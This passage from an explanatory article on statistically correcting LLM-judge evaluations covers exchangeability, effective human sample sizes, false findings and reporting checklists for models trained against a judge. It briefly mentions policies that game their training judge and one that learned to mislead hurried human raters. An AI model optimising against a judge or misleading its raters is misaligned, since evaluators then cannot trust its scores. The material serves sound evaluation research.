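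In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, Tan and Zrnic (2026) estimate a judge's error on a new model without any human ratings of that model's answers, using the judge's errors on earlier models that people did rate. With 19 earlier models, there is at least a 95% probability that the judge's error on the new model will be no larger than its largest error on the earlier ones, leaving aside sampling error.

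This requires the models to be "exchangeable", which roughly means that nothing sets the new one apart from the others in advance. A policy trained against the judge doesn't meet that condition if the earlier models were ordinary chatbots. It might if all 19 were trained against the same judge in the same way, but few developers will have rated that many such policies.

### How many ratings are enough

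*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to work out how these corrections behave with small samples, and introduces evalstats, a free program that applies them. The paper recommends at least 30 human ratings for each model or condition, and evalstats gives no corrected results with fewer than 15. When models are compared on the same prompts, people should rate every model's answers to the sampled prompts.

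How much the judge helps depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its scores and the human ratings. The combined data are worth about as much as this many human ratings:

effective ratings = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of answers rated by people and N is the number scored by the judge. With n = 30, N = 1,000 and ρ² = 0.4, the result is 49. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

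Judges may do worse than that at predicting individual votes between two chatbots. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of human preferences. If there are no ties and each side wins about half the time, that corresponds to a ρ² of only 0.13. Detecting a 55% win rate would then take about 675 human votes instead of 780, no matter how many pairs the judge compared.

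The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with humans. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, uncorrected judge scores produced the most false findings when agreement between judge and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, presumably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

LLM judges can agree well with human raters and still produce a false finding. In one test, six LLM judges scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores reached "substantial agreement" with human raters. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters' scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47). After correction with 30 human ratings per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random samples, and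 3.7% of them led to a false finding.

A correction can also reveal a real gain that the judge missed. In a synthetic example, Arawjo compared two prompts for writing feedback, one of which made the writing plainer and shorter. The judge favoured longer writing and scored the plainer version 0.08 points lower out of 25. After correction with 15 human ratings per version, the plainer version was estimated to be 1.43 points better (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32), close to the true gain of 1.5. A judge could similarly miss the gain when a developer successfully trains a small model to be brief.

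Small samples are less reliable when errors are rare but large. If a judge overrates 1 answer in 50 by 8 points, its average is 0.16 too high. A sample of 30 answers has a 55% chance of containing none of these errors, in which case the correction misses the bias and the interval is too narrow. The raters' own mistakes also carry over into the corrected estimate. If a policy has learned to mislead hurried people, as Wen's did, that will raise the corrected estimate.

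Arawjo also warns against tuning the judge's prompt on the same human-rated answers used for the correction. The judge would fit those answers unusually well, as Wahi's judge did, so the correction would underestimate the judge's error on the other answers.

### What to report

Fiedler and Arawjo both offer checklists for evaluations that use LLM judges. They don't ask for the relationship between the training judge and the evaluator, the change in length or the score curve, presumably because they aren't specifically about models trained against a judge. Combined with those three items, the most relevant points are:

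- **The training judge, the evaluator and how they are related.** Arawjo asks for the evaluator's exact version, prompt and settings. Pombal and colleagues' results are a reason to name the training judge too and say whether the two share a model family or training data.
- **Whether the gain is corrected.** Fiedler asks for the method and whether each model had its own human labels.
- **The human sample.** Arawjo asks how researchers chose the answers, who rated them and how well the raters agreed.
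- **The interval.** Both checklists include one, and Fiedler also asks which sources of uncertainty it covers.
- **The judge's accuracy on each model's answers.** Fiedler asks for its error rates and Arawjo for ρ².
- **The change in length.** Dubois and colleagues list the average length of each model's answers beside its win rate.
- **The score curve over training.** Gao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues plotted the training judge's score together with a second judge's, which shows when the two began to diverge.

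For the invented example, a short report might read: "We trained the model for 800 steps against a Qwen judge and evaluated it with a Llama judge, whose average score rose from 6.0 to 7.5. Answers grew from 190 to 260 words. Three raters who didn't know which model wrote each answer rated 100 random answers from each model. The corrected gain is 0.1 points (95% interval −0.2 to 0.4). The Qwen judge's score rose throughout training, while the Llama judge's levelled off after step 300."
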